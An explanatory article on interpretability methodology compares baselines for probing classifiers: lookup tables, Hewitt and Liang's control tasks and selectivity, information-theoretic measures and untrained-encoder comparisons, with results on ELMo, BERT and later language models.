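# Which baseline separates what a representation encodes from what a probe learns

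## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A neural network that processes language turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector, and computes a new vector for it at each layer. The numbers are not labelled, so to find out whether they contain information about a property, such as whether the word is a noun, researchers train a second, much smaller model to predict that property from the vector. The second model is called a probe, or probing classifier, and the vector is called a representation. When a probe predicts well, researchers commonly conclude that the representation encodes the property.

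However, a probe is itself trained on many thousands of labelled examples, and part of its success may come from those examples rather than from what the network computed. Separating the two requires a comparison. Researchers have proposed several since 2018, but they disagree about which one works.

### The procedure

Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2022) traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Much of the later argument has centered on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labeling each word in a sentence with its grammatical category. The usual English data come from the Penn Treebank, a body of Wall Street Journal text in which every word has one of 45 tags. In "Soon she was running the office", an example from Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*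 (2018), "soon" is tagged as an adverb and "office" as a singular noun.

The experimenter freezes the weights of a trained network and runs the tagged sentences through it. For each word, the experimenter stores the vector from one chosen layer with the word's tag. The standard split of the Penn Treebank yields 950,028 of these pairs for training, 40,117 for development and 56,684 for testing (Voita and Titov, 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*). The probe learns from the training pairs to predict each word's tag from that word's vector alone. The development pairs help to decide when to stop training. Accuracy is the share of test words that the probe tags correctly.

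Each of those pairs stands for a token, which is one occurrence of a word in running text. A word type is a dictionary entry, so "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types. ELMo and BERT, the networks used in most of the founding experiments, give the two occurrences of "the" different vectors because the surrounding words differ. ELMo, from 2018, runs two layers of a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions. BERT, published in 2019, is a transformer, in which every word's vector can draw on all the others at each layer. Both systems are now old, but the experiments on them are still useful as evidence about method.

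The experimenter must also choose a probe family, the set of functions that training can produce. A linear probe computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*). For each tag, it takes a weighted sum of the entries of the vector *h*, and the softmax turns those sums into probabilities. A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers, as in softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*)), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The hidden layers let it use combinations of features that no weighted sum can express. Even a probe with one hidden layer can have many weights. Zhang and Bowman used vectors of 1,000 numbers and a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which for 45 tags comes to about 1.05 million weights, more than one for every token in the training set. A linear probe on the same vectors would have about 45,000.

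### What a word list can do alone

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" For part-of-speech tagging, a good way to answer is to compare the score with that of a lookup table, which needs no neural network. Zhang and Bowman built one by recording each word's most frequent tag in the training text and giving the word that tag wherever it appeared in the test text. Words outside a 50,000-word vocabulary all shared one entry. The table tagged 89.9% of test tokens correctly when built from all the training sentences, 88.6% with a tenth of them, and 81.8% with a hundredth.

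So 87.8% would be a poor score on this task but a very good one on supertagging, another task in the same study, where the same kind of table gets only 71.6%. Supertagging uses 1,327 finer tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what accuracy the words alone would give.

The table does well because most English words nearly always take the same tag, but it makes errors on words whose tag varies. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "blind", which is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". A table must get one of them wrong. In Zhang and Bowman's study, a probe on the best trained network, a language model that reads text in both directions, reached 97.0% accuracy. That is 7.1 points above the table's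 89.9%, out of a possible 10.1.

A probe can learn such a table by itself. When Zhang and Bowman gave their probe a fixed random vector for each word, it reached about 90% accuracy. The vectors contained no information about grammar and only distinguished one word from another, so the probe learned the rest from the training labels. Almost all of a score that looks impressive can therefore come from the probe.

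The last seven points are harder to attribute. Tagging "blind" requires context, and because the probe's input is a single vector, the network must have put that context into the vector. But a network with random weights also mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe with enough data may learn which mixtures go with which tags.

The best-known statement of the problem is in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). When a probe scores well, they asked, can one conclude that the representation "encodes linguistic structure, or has the probe just learned the task?" They worried because, if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results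 depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Two other limits remain even if this problem is solved. First, a high score does not show that the network uses the property to make its predictions, since a probe finds only a correlation between vectors and labels. Belinkov cites experiments in which removing a property with a high probe score from the vectors did not always hurt the network's predictions much. Second, a low score does not show that the property is absent. Braun (2026) notes in *Excess Separability* that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place the experimenter probed.

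### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Accuracy measures only how often the probe's top choice is right. Several of the rival positions use finer measures from information theory, which express uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

In an invented text with equal numbers of nouns, adjectives, verbs and adverbs, an unseen word has four equally likely tags, and two yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. The entropy of the tag, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), is 2 bits. If the representation R always narrows the options to two equally likely tags, noun or adjective for half of the words and verb or adverb for the other half, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. This is the conditional entropy, H(T | R). Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), which is also 1 bit.

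Nobody running a real experiment knows the true probabilities, so a probe has to stand in for them. Suppose the probe fits badly. When the options are noun and adjective, it gives probability 1/2 to noun and 1/4 to adjective, and wastes 1/8 on each of the tags that the vector has ruled out; for verbs and adverbs it makes the matching mistake. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag. That is 1 bit for half of the words and 2 bits for the rest, or 1.5 bits on average. The excess over the true 1 bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the real ones:

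cross-entropy (1.5) = conditional entropy (1) + divergence (0.5).

Because the divergence is never negative, a probe can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling error, so an estimate of mutual information from its cross-entropy (here 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits) can only be too low. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this fault. The probe's top choice is right half of the time, as is the top choice of a perfect probe, which would give probability 1/2 to each of the two options that remain possible.

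The English text that Pimentel and colleagues used has 16 part-of-speech tags and a tag entropy of 3.61 bits, compared with 4 bits if all the tags were equally common. Their best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag. By that estimate, BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag, but this does not show how much of that information the word alone would provide.

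### What a baseline can vary

A baseline keeps most of the experiment fixed and changes one part, which can be the labels, the network or the probe's input. Each of these choices is the basis for a position in the dispute.

Hewitt and Liang keep the vectors unchanged but replace the labels, giving each word type a random tag that stays the same throughout the text. A probe can then score well only by memorising which tag goes with each word type. They call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe could have achieved much of its real-task score by memorising.

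Zhang and Bowman replace the trained encoder with an untrained one that has the same design but random weights. They run the same sentences through it and train the same probe on the resulting representations. None of this probe's accuracy comes from training the encoder, so only the additional accuracy reached with the trained encoder is attributed to that training.

A third group of researchers uses baselined probing, which subtracts the score of a probe trained on a simpler representation, typically a word vector that ignores context. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, found a flaw in this subtraction. A representation that encoded a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it would score below the word vector, because such cases are rare, even though it would contain the information researchers hope to find. Their remedy, conditional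 probing, gives the probe both vectors together and measures the improvement over the word vector alone. They express this improvement as usable information, the reduction in uncertainty that a given family of probes can achieve.

These comparisons address different doubts, and a representation may pass one and fail another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models during pretraining, uses all of them: a probe on the untrained network, a probe with shuffled labels, and a probe on the prompt's tokens. It also uses a probe on random noise.

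Pimentel and colleagues reject the problem that these baselines are meant to solve, calling Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy. They argue that if probing means estimating mutual information, a probe that has learned the task has shown that the information is there. The best probe is then the most accurate one, however complex, because its predicted distribution diverges least from the true one. They compare BERT with context-free word vectors to measure what context adds, not to check the probe. They also accept the awkward consequence that BERT's vectors cannot hold more information about the tags than the raw sentence does, because no computation can add information to its input (the data-processing inequality).

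Voita and Titov replace accuracy with a measure of effort. They imagine one person sending the tags to another who has only the vectors. If both have the same probe, the message takes as many bits as the cross-entropy summed over the data. But the receiver also needs the probe, so the bits needed to send it are added to give the description length. A probe that had to memorise thousands of words has a longer description length than an equally accurate probe that found a simple rule. Random baselines are still useful as illustrations, but the measure is meant to work without the manual tuning of probe size or training data that earlier comparisons needed.

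The founding papers appeared within four years:

| Year | Work | Networks probed | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Zhang and Bowman | Recurrent networks trained on translation, language modelling and two other tasks | Accuracy beside that of an untrained encoder and a lookup table |
| 2019 | Hewitt and Liang | ELMo | Selectivity |
| 2020 | Pimentel and colleagues | Multilingual BERT, in eleven languages | Mutual information, from the best probe they could train |
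| 2020 | Voita and Titov | ELMo | Description length |
| 2021 | Hewitt and colleagues | ELMo and RoBERTa, a successor of BERT | Usable information beyond a baseline |

### The same question in 2026

Researchers now probe large language models for much more than grammar, but they still have to show that a probe's accuracy doesn't come from the probe learning the task itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took internal states from LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as the models reasoned step by step. They trained probes to predict which states would produce the right answer when copied into a run without the reasoning. They chose linear probes, which they considered too simple to learn the task, citing Hewitt and Liang, and they also ran control tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study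 of how models count characters, argues that control tasks do not apply to its experiments because no word appears in both the training and the test data, so memorising words would not help.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how impressive a probe's accuracy looks. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on a deeper layer picks out one of ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy. That is 53 points better than a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scores 10.6%, about chance. But it is only about nine points better than a probe on the model's initial word vectors (54.5%) or a simple classifier on weighted word counts (54.6%).

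Shuffled labels are a weak test because a probe trained on random labels will miss the true answers however powerful it is. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a probe able to attend to many tokens predicted the final answers of the model DeepSeek-R1 with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. The same kind of probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, and the paper treats this as evidence that the powerful probe reads out information already present. Hewitt and Liang avoided the problem by giving each word the same random label in training and test, so that a probe could score well by memorising the labels.

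A modern counterpart of the lookup table is a classifier given only a surface description of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used such classifiers to recheck four influential claims about what language models represent. In one case, probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal states with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier using short word sequences from the same conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The comparison gave much stronger support to another claim, that models represent whether a statement is true. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the text-only classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance.

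## Selectivity: comparing against random labels for each word

A probe that learns only each word's most common tag correctly tags about 90% of the words in English text. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure how much of this learning a given probe can do.

### Building the control task

In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, each word type gets one random tag and keeps it throughout the text. Suppose "the" is assigned past-tense verb, "cat" preposition, "saw" adjective and "dog" adverb. The right answers for "the cat saw the dog" are verb, preposition, adjective, verb, adverb. "Saw" is also an adjective in "he bought a saw", although in the real task it is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. Hewitt and Liang draw each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data, so the two tasks have a similar mix of common and rare labels.

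Each word's label is drawn at random, without regard to meaning, grammar or spelling, so nothing the network learned about language helps to predict it. A real tagger can use the fact that "cat" and "dog" occur in similar places, but here the label of "cat" doesn't help predict the label of "dog". A probe can still learn the task because each word keeps its label. It must identify the word from its vector and memorize that word's label, which for 10,000 word types means memorizing 10,000 unrelated labels.

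A probe cannot memorize labels for words missing from its training data. Its control accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose words appear in that data, plus the share that are new but guessed correctly. Pimentel and colleagues give this limit as 1 minus the product of the share of new tokens and the error rate of always guessing the most common label. If 4% of test tokens were new words and the guess were right for 15% of them, the limit would be 1 − 0.04 × 0.85, or 96.6%.

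Hewitt and Liang built another control task for dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, each word except the root points to its head, the word it depends on. In "the cat saw the dog", "cat" and "dog" both point to "saw", and each "the" points to the noun after it. The probe has to output the position of each word's head. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to itself, attach to the first word of the sentence, or attach to the last word. These rules work for sentences of any length, whereas a fixed random position such as 17 would not exist in a five-word sentence. If "cat" is assigned the last-word rule, its correct label is position 5 in this sentence and position 12 in a twelve-word sentence.

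### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran both pairs of tasks on the first layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with probes that have one or two hidden layers. For dependency edges, where the probe has to compare two words, the simplest probe was bilinear. It scores each candidate head *j* for word *i* by the product *h*ⱼᵀ*Ah*ᵢ, where *A* is a learned weight matrix. The default setting had 1,000 hidden units and no dropout. Each pair of numbers in the table shows accuracy on the real task, then on the control task.

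| Probe | Setting | Tagging: real / control | Selectivity | Edges: real / control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tagging), bilinear (edges) | Default | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 / 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 / 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | Hand-picked | 97.0 / 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 / 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 |
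| | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 / 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 / 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | Hand-picked | 97.2 / 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 / 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 |
| | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.4 / 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 / 93.5 | 1.3 |
| | Hand-picked | 97.2 / 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 / 89.8 | 3.0 |

On real tagging, the linear probe scores 97.2% and the probe with one hidden layer scores 97.3%. On the control task, they score 71.2% and 92.8%. The hidden layer therefore barely changes the accuracy that researchers usually report, but it makes the probe much better at reproducing arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this extra capacity may explain the small gain on real tagging. Even the linear probe is fairly good at memorising the random labels.

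The hand-picked tagging probes have only 10 hidden units, or in the linear case a weight matrix of rank 10. Cutting the one-hidden-layer probe from 1,000 units to 10 lowers control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6% but accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the units were unnecessary for tagging. Counting weights is a poor substitute for a control task. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so the small one-layer probe and the rank-10 linear probe, whose matrix is the product of two narrow ones, each have about 10,700 weights. They differ only in the one-layer probe's ReLU step, which raises accuracy by 0.2 points on real tags and 16.6 points on random ones.

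Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, made the tagging probes with hidden layers slightly less selective at a rate of 0.4, although they most needed restraining. It made the linear and bilinear probes more selective. Dropout sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, and people use it to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Narrowing that gap does little to discourage a probe from memorising word labels, because a memorised label is as correct in the test text as in the training text. Stopping training early also did little for tagging. Smaller hidden layers and weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved selectivity at some settings. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also improved it, but considerably reduced accuracy on the real task for dependency edges.

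In the dependency results, the probe with one hidden layer does better on random rules than on real grammar at default settings. This may be partly because each word has only three possible rules, which is easier than storing one of 45 tags. Hewitt and Liang give the bilinear probe's selectivity without regularisation as 16.7, but that figure is for the probe with dropout. Without dropout, it is 6.6, or 6.7 in a separate run in the same paper. The bilinear probe is still the most selective of the three at default settings, but its lead over the probe with one hidden layer is about 7 points, not 17.

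### What the position assumes

The argument from these numbers is that if a probe tags well but is bad at memorising arbitrary facts about words, it must be relying on some structure that the network has put into its vectors. On this view, a property is encoded if a probe that is poor at such memorisation can still read it.

Hewitt illustrates the worry behind this comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanied the 2019 paper. He imagines a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network whose output does not distinguish R from S. If the network's vectors identify each word, a probe can learn from its labels that certain words are R and others S. The probe then distinguishes R from S even though the network does not. Hewitt compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures, which nobody would take as evidence that the camera had learned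 to classify images.

High selectivity rules out a memorised word list, but not everything else a probe might learn from its labels. ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, so a probe could learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs. This one rule covers many words, so even a probe with little capacity for memorising can learn it. The random labels follow no such rules, so control accuracy would stay low and selectivity would be high even if the probe had learned the rule from its labels and ELMo had not encoded it.

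### A control task without ambiguity

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines, but they object to how Hewitt and Liang construct this one. Fixing one label per word removes ambiguity. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. They argue that this, combined with the random labels, makes the task rather trivial and unlike natural language.

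The best reply is that the control task is meant to measure memorisation, so it doesn't have to look like language. It does need a pattern that a probe can apply to new text, and each word's fixed label supplies one. This reply justifies using control accuracy as a measurement, but not subtracting it from real accuracy, because the two tasks can have different maximum accuracies.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on ELMo's layer 0, which gives each word a vector that ignores context. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, for a selectivity of −2.6. The noun "love" and the verb "love" have the same vector, so no probe can get all the real tags right, whereas a word's random label is the same in every context. Taken literally, the result would mean that word vectors hold less information about grammar than about random labels.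 Voita and Titov then tried ten combinations of probe depth and size, and in eight of them the probes were more accurate on the random labels.

The control task shows only how much the linear probe could have memorised on the real task, and nobody knows how much it did memorise. Selectivity is therefore not the accuracy that remains after removing memorisation, and the linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that ELMo contributed 26 points of accuracy and the probe 71.2.

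Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the best possible solution to the control task is a lookup program with no learned parameters, which guesses the most common label for new words. This seems awkward for a test meant to expose overly powerful probes.

But such a program stores the whole training vocabulary and is given the word itself, whereas a probe has to identify the word from a vector. As a probe, the lookup program would reach the ceiling on the control task and only about 90% on real tags. Its selectivity would probably be negative, which is appropriate for a word list. The objection does show that selectivity cannot serve as a general measure of simplicity, since a method with nothing to train would get one of the worst scores.

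### Whether memorising should count against a probe

Pimentel and colleagues ask, "But why should we punish memorization?" People learn words by memorising them, and a good deal of linguistic competence consists of memorised facts. Selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, so it seems biased against part of the linguistic knowledge it is meant to detect.

The reply depends on whether the network or the probe did the memorising. A probe that labels "dog" as a noun tells us about the network only if the network stored that fact, rather than the probe learning it from its training labels. German gender is a useful example because a noun's gender is often close to arbitrary, much like a control label. A network that had learned the genders might place feminine nouns together, and a small probe could then classify nouns that were absent from its own training data. A probe that had memorised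 the genders itself would fail on those nouns. So a selective probe can find memorised knowledge if the network has stored it in some orderly way.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between the network's learning and the probe's learning on Pimentel and colleagues' own terms. They rearrange the formula for a probe's cross-entropy:

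cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + divergence.

The entropy of the tags, H(T), is fixed, so a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information, which is a property of the representation, or from low divergence, which means the probe has fitted the task well. Suppose H(T) is 3.6 bits. One representation holds 3.2 bits of information about the tag, and its probe has a divergence of 0.9 bits. Another holds 3.0 bits, and its probe has a divergence of 0.5 bits. The cross-entropies are 1.3 and 1.1 bits, so the representation with less information gets the better score.

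This shows that a probe's score mixes two things, which can make comparisons between representations misleading. It does not show that a well-fitted probe overstates the information in a vector, since both estimates, 2.3 and 2.5 bits, are below the true value. If a researcher wants to measure mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues are right that a probe which learns the task better only makes the estimate more accurate. Their objection no longer applies when the question is what the network has done to make the property easy to read. Hewitt takes that view in a later essay, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* (2021), arguing that a system knows "exactly what it makes easier to predict".

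### Information that a selective probe misses

The most serious objection is that a selective probe may simply be too weak. Hewitt and Liang had given an example of the opposite danger, a probe that is too powerful. They compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The linear probes tended to confuse adjectives with nouns, as in "rental equipment", where "rental" is labeled an adjective in the treebank. The more powerful probes handled those cases better, but they often tagged names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang guess that these probes combined two separate signals, "ends like a plural" and "is a name", into a category that the network had not formed.

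Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same errors. They argue that the more powerful probe misreads the representation less often overall because it is more accurate overall. Neither side ran an experiment that would settle the disagreement. The more powerful probe's overall advantage on tagging is also only 0.1 points, which is weak evidence for a general claim about which probe is more faithful.

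Dependency edges are a better test because the differences in accuracy are larger. With dropout, the probe with two hidden layers finds 94.7% of heads with a selectivity of 1.3, and the bilinear probe finds 90.4% with a selectivity of 16.7. A researcher who always chose the more selective probe would lose 4.3 points of accuracy, some of which may reflect syntax that the network encodes in a form that a bilinear function cannot extract. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that some information about syntactic trees is not available to a bilinear probe, and that one might therefore prefer a probe with hidden layers and make it as selective as possible. Doing so also lowers accuracy on the real task, by 1.8 points for the one-layer probe and 1.1 for the two-layer probe at the hand-picked settings.

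*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the original critique, concedes that choosing probes by accuracy alone reveals nothing about the representations. It adds that choosing by simplicity alone also fails, because the simplest probes do best on vectors that only identify the word.

### A diagnostic, and a poor rule for choosing probes

The objections about missed information and mismatched ceilings are enough to defeat selectivity as a rule for choosing probes, but the other two are not. Random labels test memorisation, so a lookup program should be expected to succeed on them. The appeal to linguistic competence does not address whether that competence belongs to the representation or the probe.

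A selection rule would also need to specify how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in selectivity, and no such figure exists. For dependency edges, Hewitt and Liang hand-picked a bilinear probe with 91.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 7.9, although the version with dropout had more than twice the selectivity and was only 0.6 points less accurate. Either choice is defensible, but the control task does not determine which is better.

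Later experiments found that selectivity can disagree with a baseline that uses random weights. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested three ways of reading part-of-speech tags from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Two were ordinary probes, one linear and one with hidden layers. In the third, prompting, they froze the network's weights and trained 200 artificial tokens, placed before the sentence, to make the network produce the tag itself. Prompting was the most accurate on real tags, at 94.3%, but it also scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it the least selective method (19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe). By another test, however, prompting learned the least on its own. When Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values, prompting scored only 13.1% on real tags, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, compared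 with 38.8% for the linear probe.

To explain the conflict, they ran the control task on the randomised GPT-2 as well. Accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with hidden layers and from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The network cannot have learned the random labels, but a probe still has to identify each word, which is much easier with some networks than with others. Hewitt and Liang had relied on this dependence on the representation when they compared ELMo's layers, and Hewitt wrote that the comparison "merely reopens the question".

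High accuracy combined with low control accuracy is good evidence that the probe is not relying on a memorised word list. If control accuracy is also high, the probe may have memorised the words, but the representation may still encode the property. In the tagging results, selectivity on the same ELMo vectors ranges from 3.4 to 33.0 depending on the probe. A researcher who had tried only the probes with large hidden layers would have had reason to doubt that ELMo encodes parts of speech, and trying the linear probe would have removed most of that doubt.

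In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) describe Probe-Ably, software that trains probes of many sizes and plots their accuracy and selectivity against complexity. They advise putting less trust in the accuracies once selectivity starts to fall as the probes grow. They also recommend comparing trends across representations instead of relying on any one probe's score.

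Unless the user supplies a control task, the software gives random labels to individual examples, not to word types, which can defeat the purpose. With a separate random label for every token, even a huge probe will score at chance, and selectivity is real accuracy minus a constant. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes control tasks as random labels for inputs and does not mention that each word must keep its label. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues also shuffle labels token by token, but they measure accuracy on the training text, where a powerful probe can succeed by memorising every example. Mehrafarin and Konstas keep the fixed labels but attach them to positions in a chain of reasoning, because position is the shortcut their probes could exploit.

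## Untrained encoders: comparing against the same network before training

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same design is the most direct way to separate what the network learned in training from what any network of that design would pass along. The sentences, labels and kind of probe stay the same, so if the probe does better on the trained network, the difference must come from training. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, so it cannot make this separation.

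This comparison keeps the real labels, so it avoids two problems with selectivity. The probes on the two networks classify the same ambiguous words, so neither has an easier task. If the network takes characters as input, a probe on the untrained version can also learn the "-ly" rule for adverbs, which random labels do not reveal.

### Zhang and Bowman's experiment

Zhang and Bowman used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word and update a running state. They trained them on four tasks: translating English into German, predicting the next word (language modelling), predicting an adjacent sentence (skip-thought) and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). The training text came from a single source and ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences. For the untrained encoder, they drew every weight, including the word vectors, at random between −0.1 and 0.1 and set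 the biases to zero.

They then trained probes on all, a tenth and a hundredth of the tagged sentences. The table gives the accuracy of the untrained encoder's first recurrent layer (the better of two random draws), the best language model and the lookup table of most frequent tags.

| Probe data | Tagging: untrained | Language model | Lookup | Supertagging: untrained | Language model | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
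| All | 93.8 | 97.0 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

With all the data, an encoder with random weights beats the lookup table on part-of-speech tagging by 3.9 points, more than half of the language model's 7.1-point lead. On supertagging, random weights account for nearly two thirds of the lead.

With 1% of the data, the language model loses about two points on tagging, while the untrained encoder loses 19 and falls below the lookup table. The gap between the language model and the untrained encoder grows from 3.2 points to 20.3 on tagging, and from 7.7 to 21.9 on supertagging.

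### Why random weights preserve so much

A simple recurrent network computes its state after word *i* as *h*ᵢ = *f*(*We*ᵢ + *Uh*ᵢ₋₁), where *e*ᵢ is the word's vector, *W* and *U* are weight matrices, and *f* keeps the numbers in a fixed range. Leaving out *f* and starting from zero, the state after three words is

*h*₃ = *We*₃ + *UWe*₂ + *U*²*We*₁.

Each word reaches the final state through a different matrix, so the same words in another order give a different state. If multiplying by *U* halves the length of a vector, the current word has full weight, the previous word half, and the one before that a quarter. The state then holds information mainly about recent words, even though *W* and *U* are random.

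Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they fix a random recurrent network and train only a classifier on its states. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) add a geometric reason why it works, based on Thomas Cover's 1965 result that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear projection into a high-dimensional space. They also note that the fading is a property of carefully scaled random networks, and that it is unclear whether a random LSTM has it.

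A probe with enough labels can use this record to tag ambiguous words. If it saw "can blind" tagged as a verb during training, it can recognise the combination in the test text. Many combinations recur in the full training set, but fewer do in 1% of it, which has only about 9,500 tokens. Random word vectors also do not place "can" near "may", so what the probe learns about one does not help with the other.

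Zhang and Bowman's results for the word vectors alone fit this explanation. Trained vectors do hardly better than random ones when the probe is trained on all the labels, but with 1% of the labels, trained vectors score 89.7% and random ones 79.5%. When labels are scarce, mixing in context hurts the untrained encoder. Its first recurrent layer scores five points lower than its word vectors.

To test the explanation directly, Zhang and Bowman trained a probe to identify a neighbouring word from a single state, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The probe did better with the untrained encoder than with any trained one. If probes tagged words only by memorising combinations of exact words, the untrained encoder should also have been the best for tagging, but it did much worse than the language models. They concluded that training had given the better encoders information beyond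 word identity.

Studies of whole-sentence vectors found a similar trade-off. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reported that an untrained bidirectional LSTM did very well on tests of sentence properties, and attributed this to the architecture. In Wieting and Kiela's experiments, a random recurrent network let a classifier identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for SkipThought, an encoder that had taken about a month to train. SkipThought was better at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, with 69.4% accuracy compared with 62.9% for the random network and 50% for guessing.

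### What the comparison catches, and what it assumes

Comparing against an untrained network can reveal a misleading probe result that a shuffled-label control misses. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on the language model Pythia-6.9B answered questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" almost perfectly, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 56%. But probes on the same network before any training already reached 86%, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that the model compares numbers. The likely reason is that individual numbers appeared in both the probe's training and test questions, so the probe could learn from its labels that 84 is usually the larger one. For choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", accuracy rose from 60% before the network was trained to 100% afterward, which is much stronger evidence that the network learned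 something.

The position assumes that a network encodes a property only if training made that property easier to read. This matters in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025), which probed a molecule-designing network for eleven chemical properties. An untrained copy did essentially as well on all of them, with a difference of at most 0.005 for drug-likeness. The vectors contain information about these properties, and the trained network may use it. The comparison shows only that the information comes from the description of the atoms and the network's design, so the probe scores are not evidence of learned chemistry.

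That restriction is reasonable for measuring what the network learned in training, but it is a poor definition of what the vectors contain. In the word-identity test, it would imply that trained LSTMs encode a negative amount of information about neighbouring words, because they score below the untrained LSTM.

### A verdict that depends on the amount of probe data

Equal probe accuracy can hide what an encoder learned in training. With all the probe data, the first layer of one of Zhang and Bowman's skip-thought encoders, trained on 15 million sentences, scored 93.8% on part-of-speech tagging, the same as the first layer of the untrained encoder. With 1% of the data, the trained encoder scored 85.4% and the untrained one 74.5%. Like the other trained encoders, it was worse than the untrained encoder at identifying neighbouring words, so it had probably kept less detail about the words but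 grouped them in a way that a probe could learn from far fewer examples.

Some rankings reverse with fewer labels. An autoencoder trained on the same number of sentences scored slightly below the untrained encoder with all the labels (93.1%) but well above it with 1% of them (82.3%).

Using less probe data therefore makes the comparison more sensitive here, but nobody has shown what amount is right. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, looked for a result in learning theory that would establish when a training set is too small for a probe to learn the task by itself, and did not find one. They also found that a small training set can favour the simpler representation. When they trained probes to name the grammatical relation between two words, the probes did better on BERT's context-free word vectors than on its sixth layer with up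 to 1,024 training examples, and better on the sixth layer only with more. They suggest that a probe with few examples relies on easy clues, such as the word "the", which are clearest in the word vectors.

These results are compatible with Zhang and Bowman's, because BERT's word vectors are themselves trained. In both experiments, a probe with few labels did best when similar words already had similar vectors. But these results also show that training a probe on less data does not always reveal what the deeper layers have learned.

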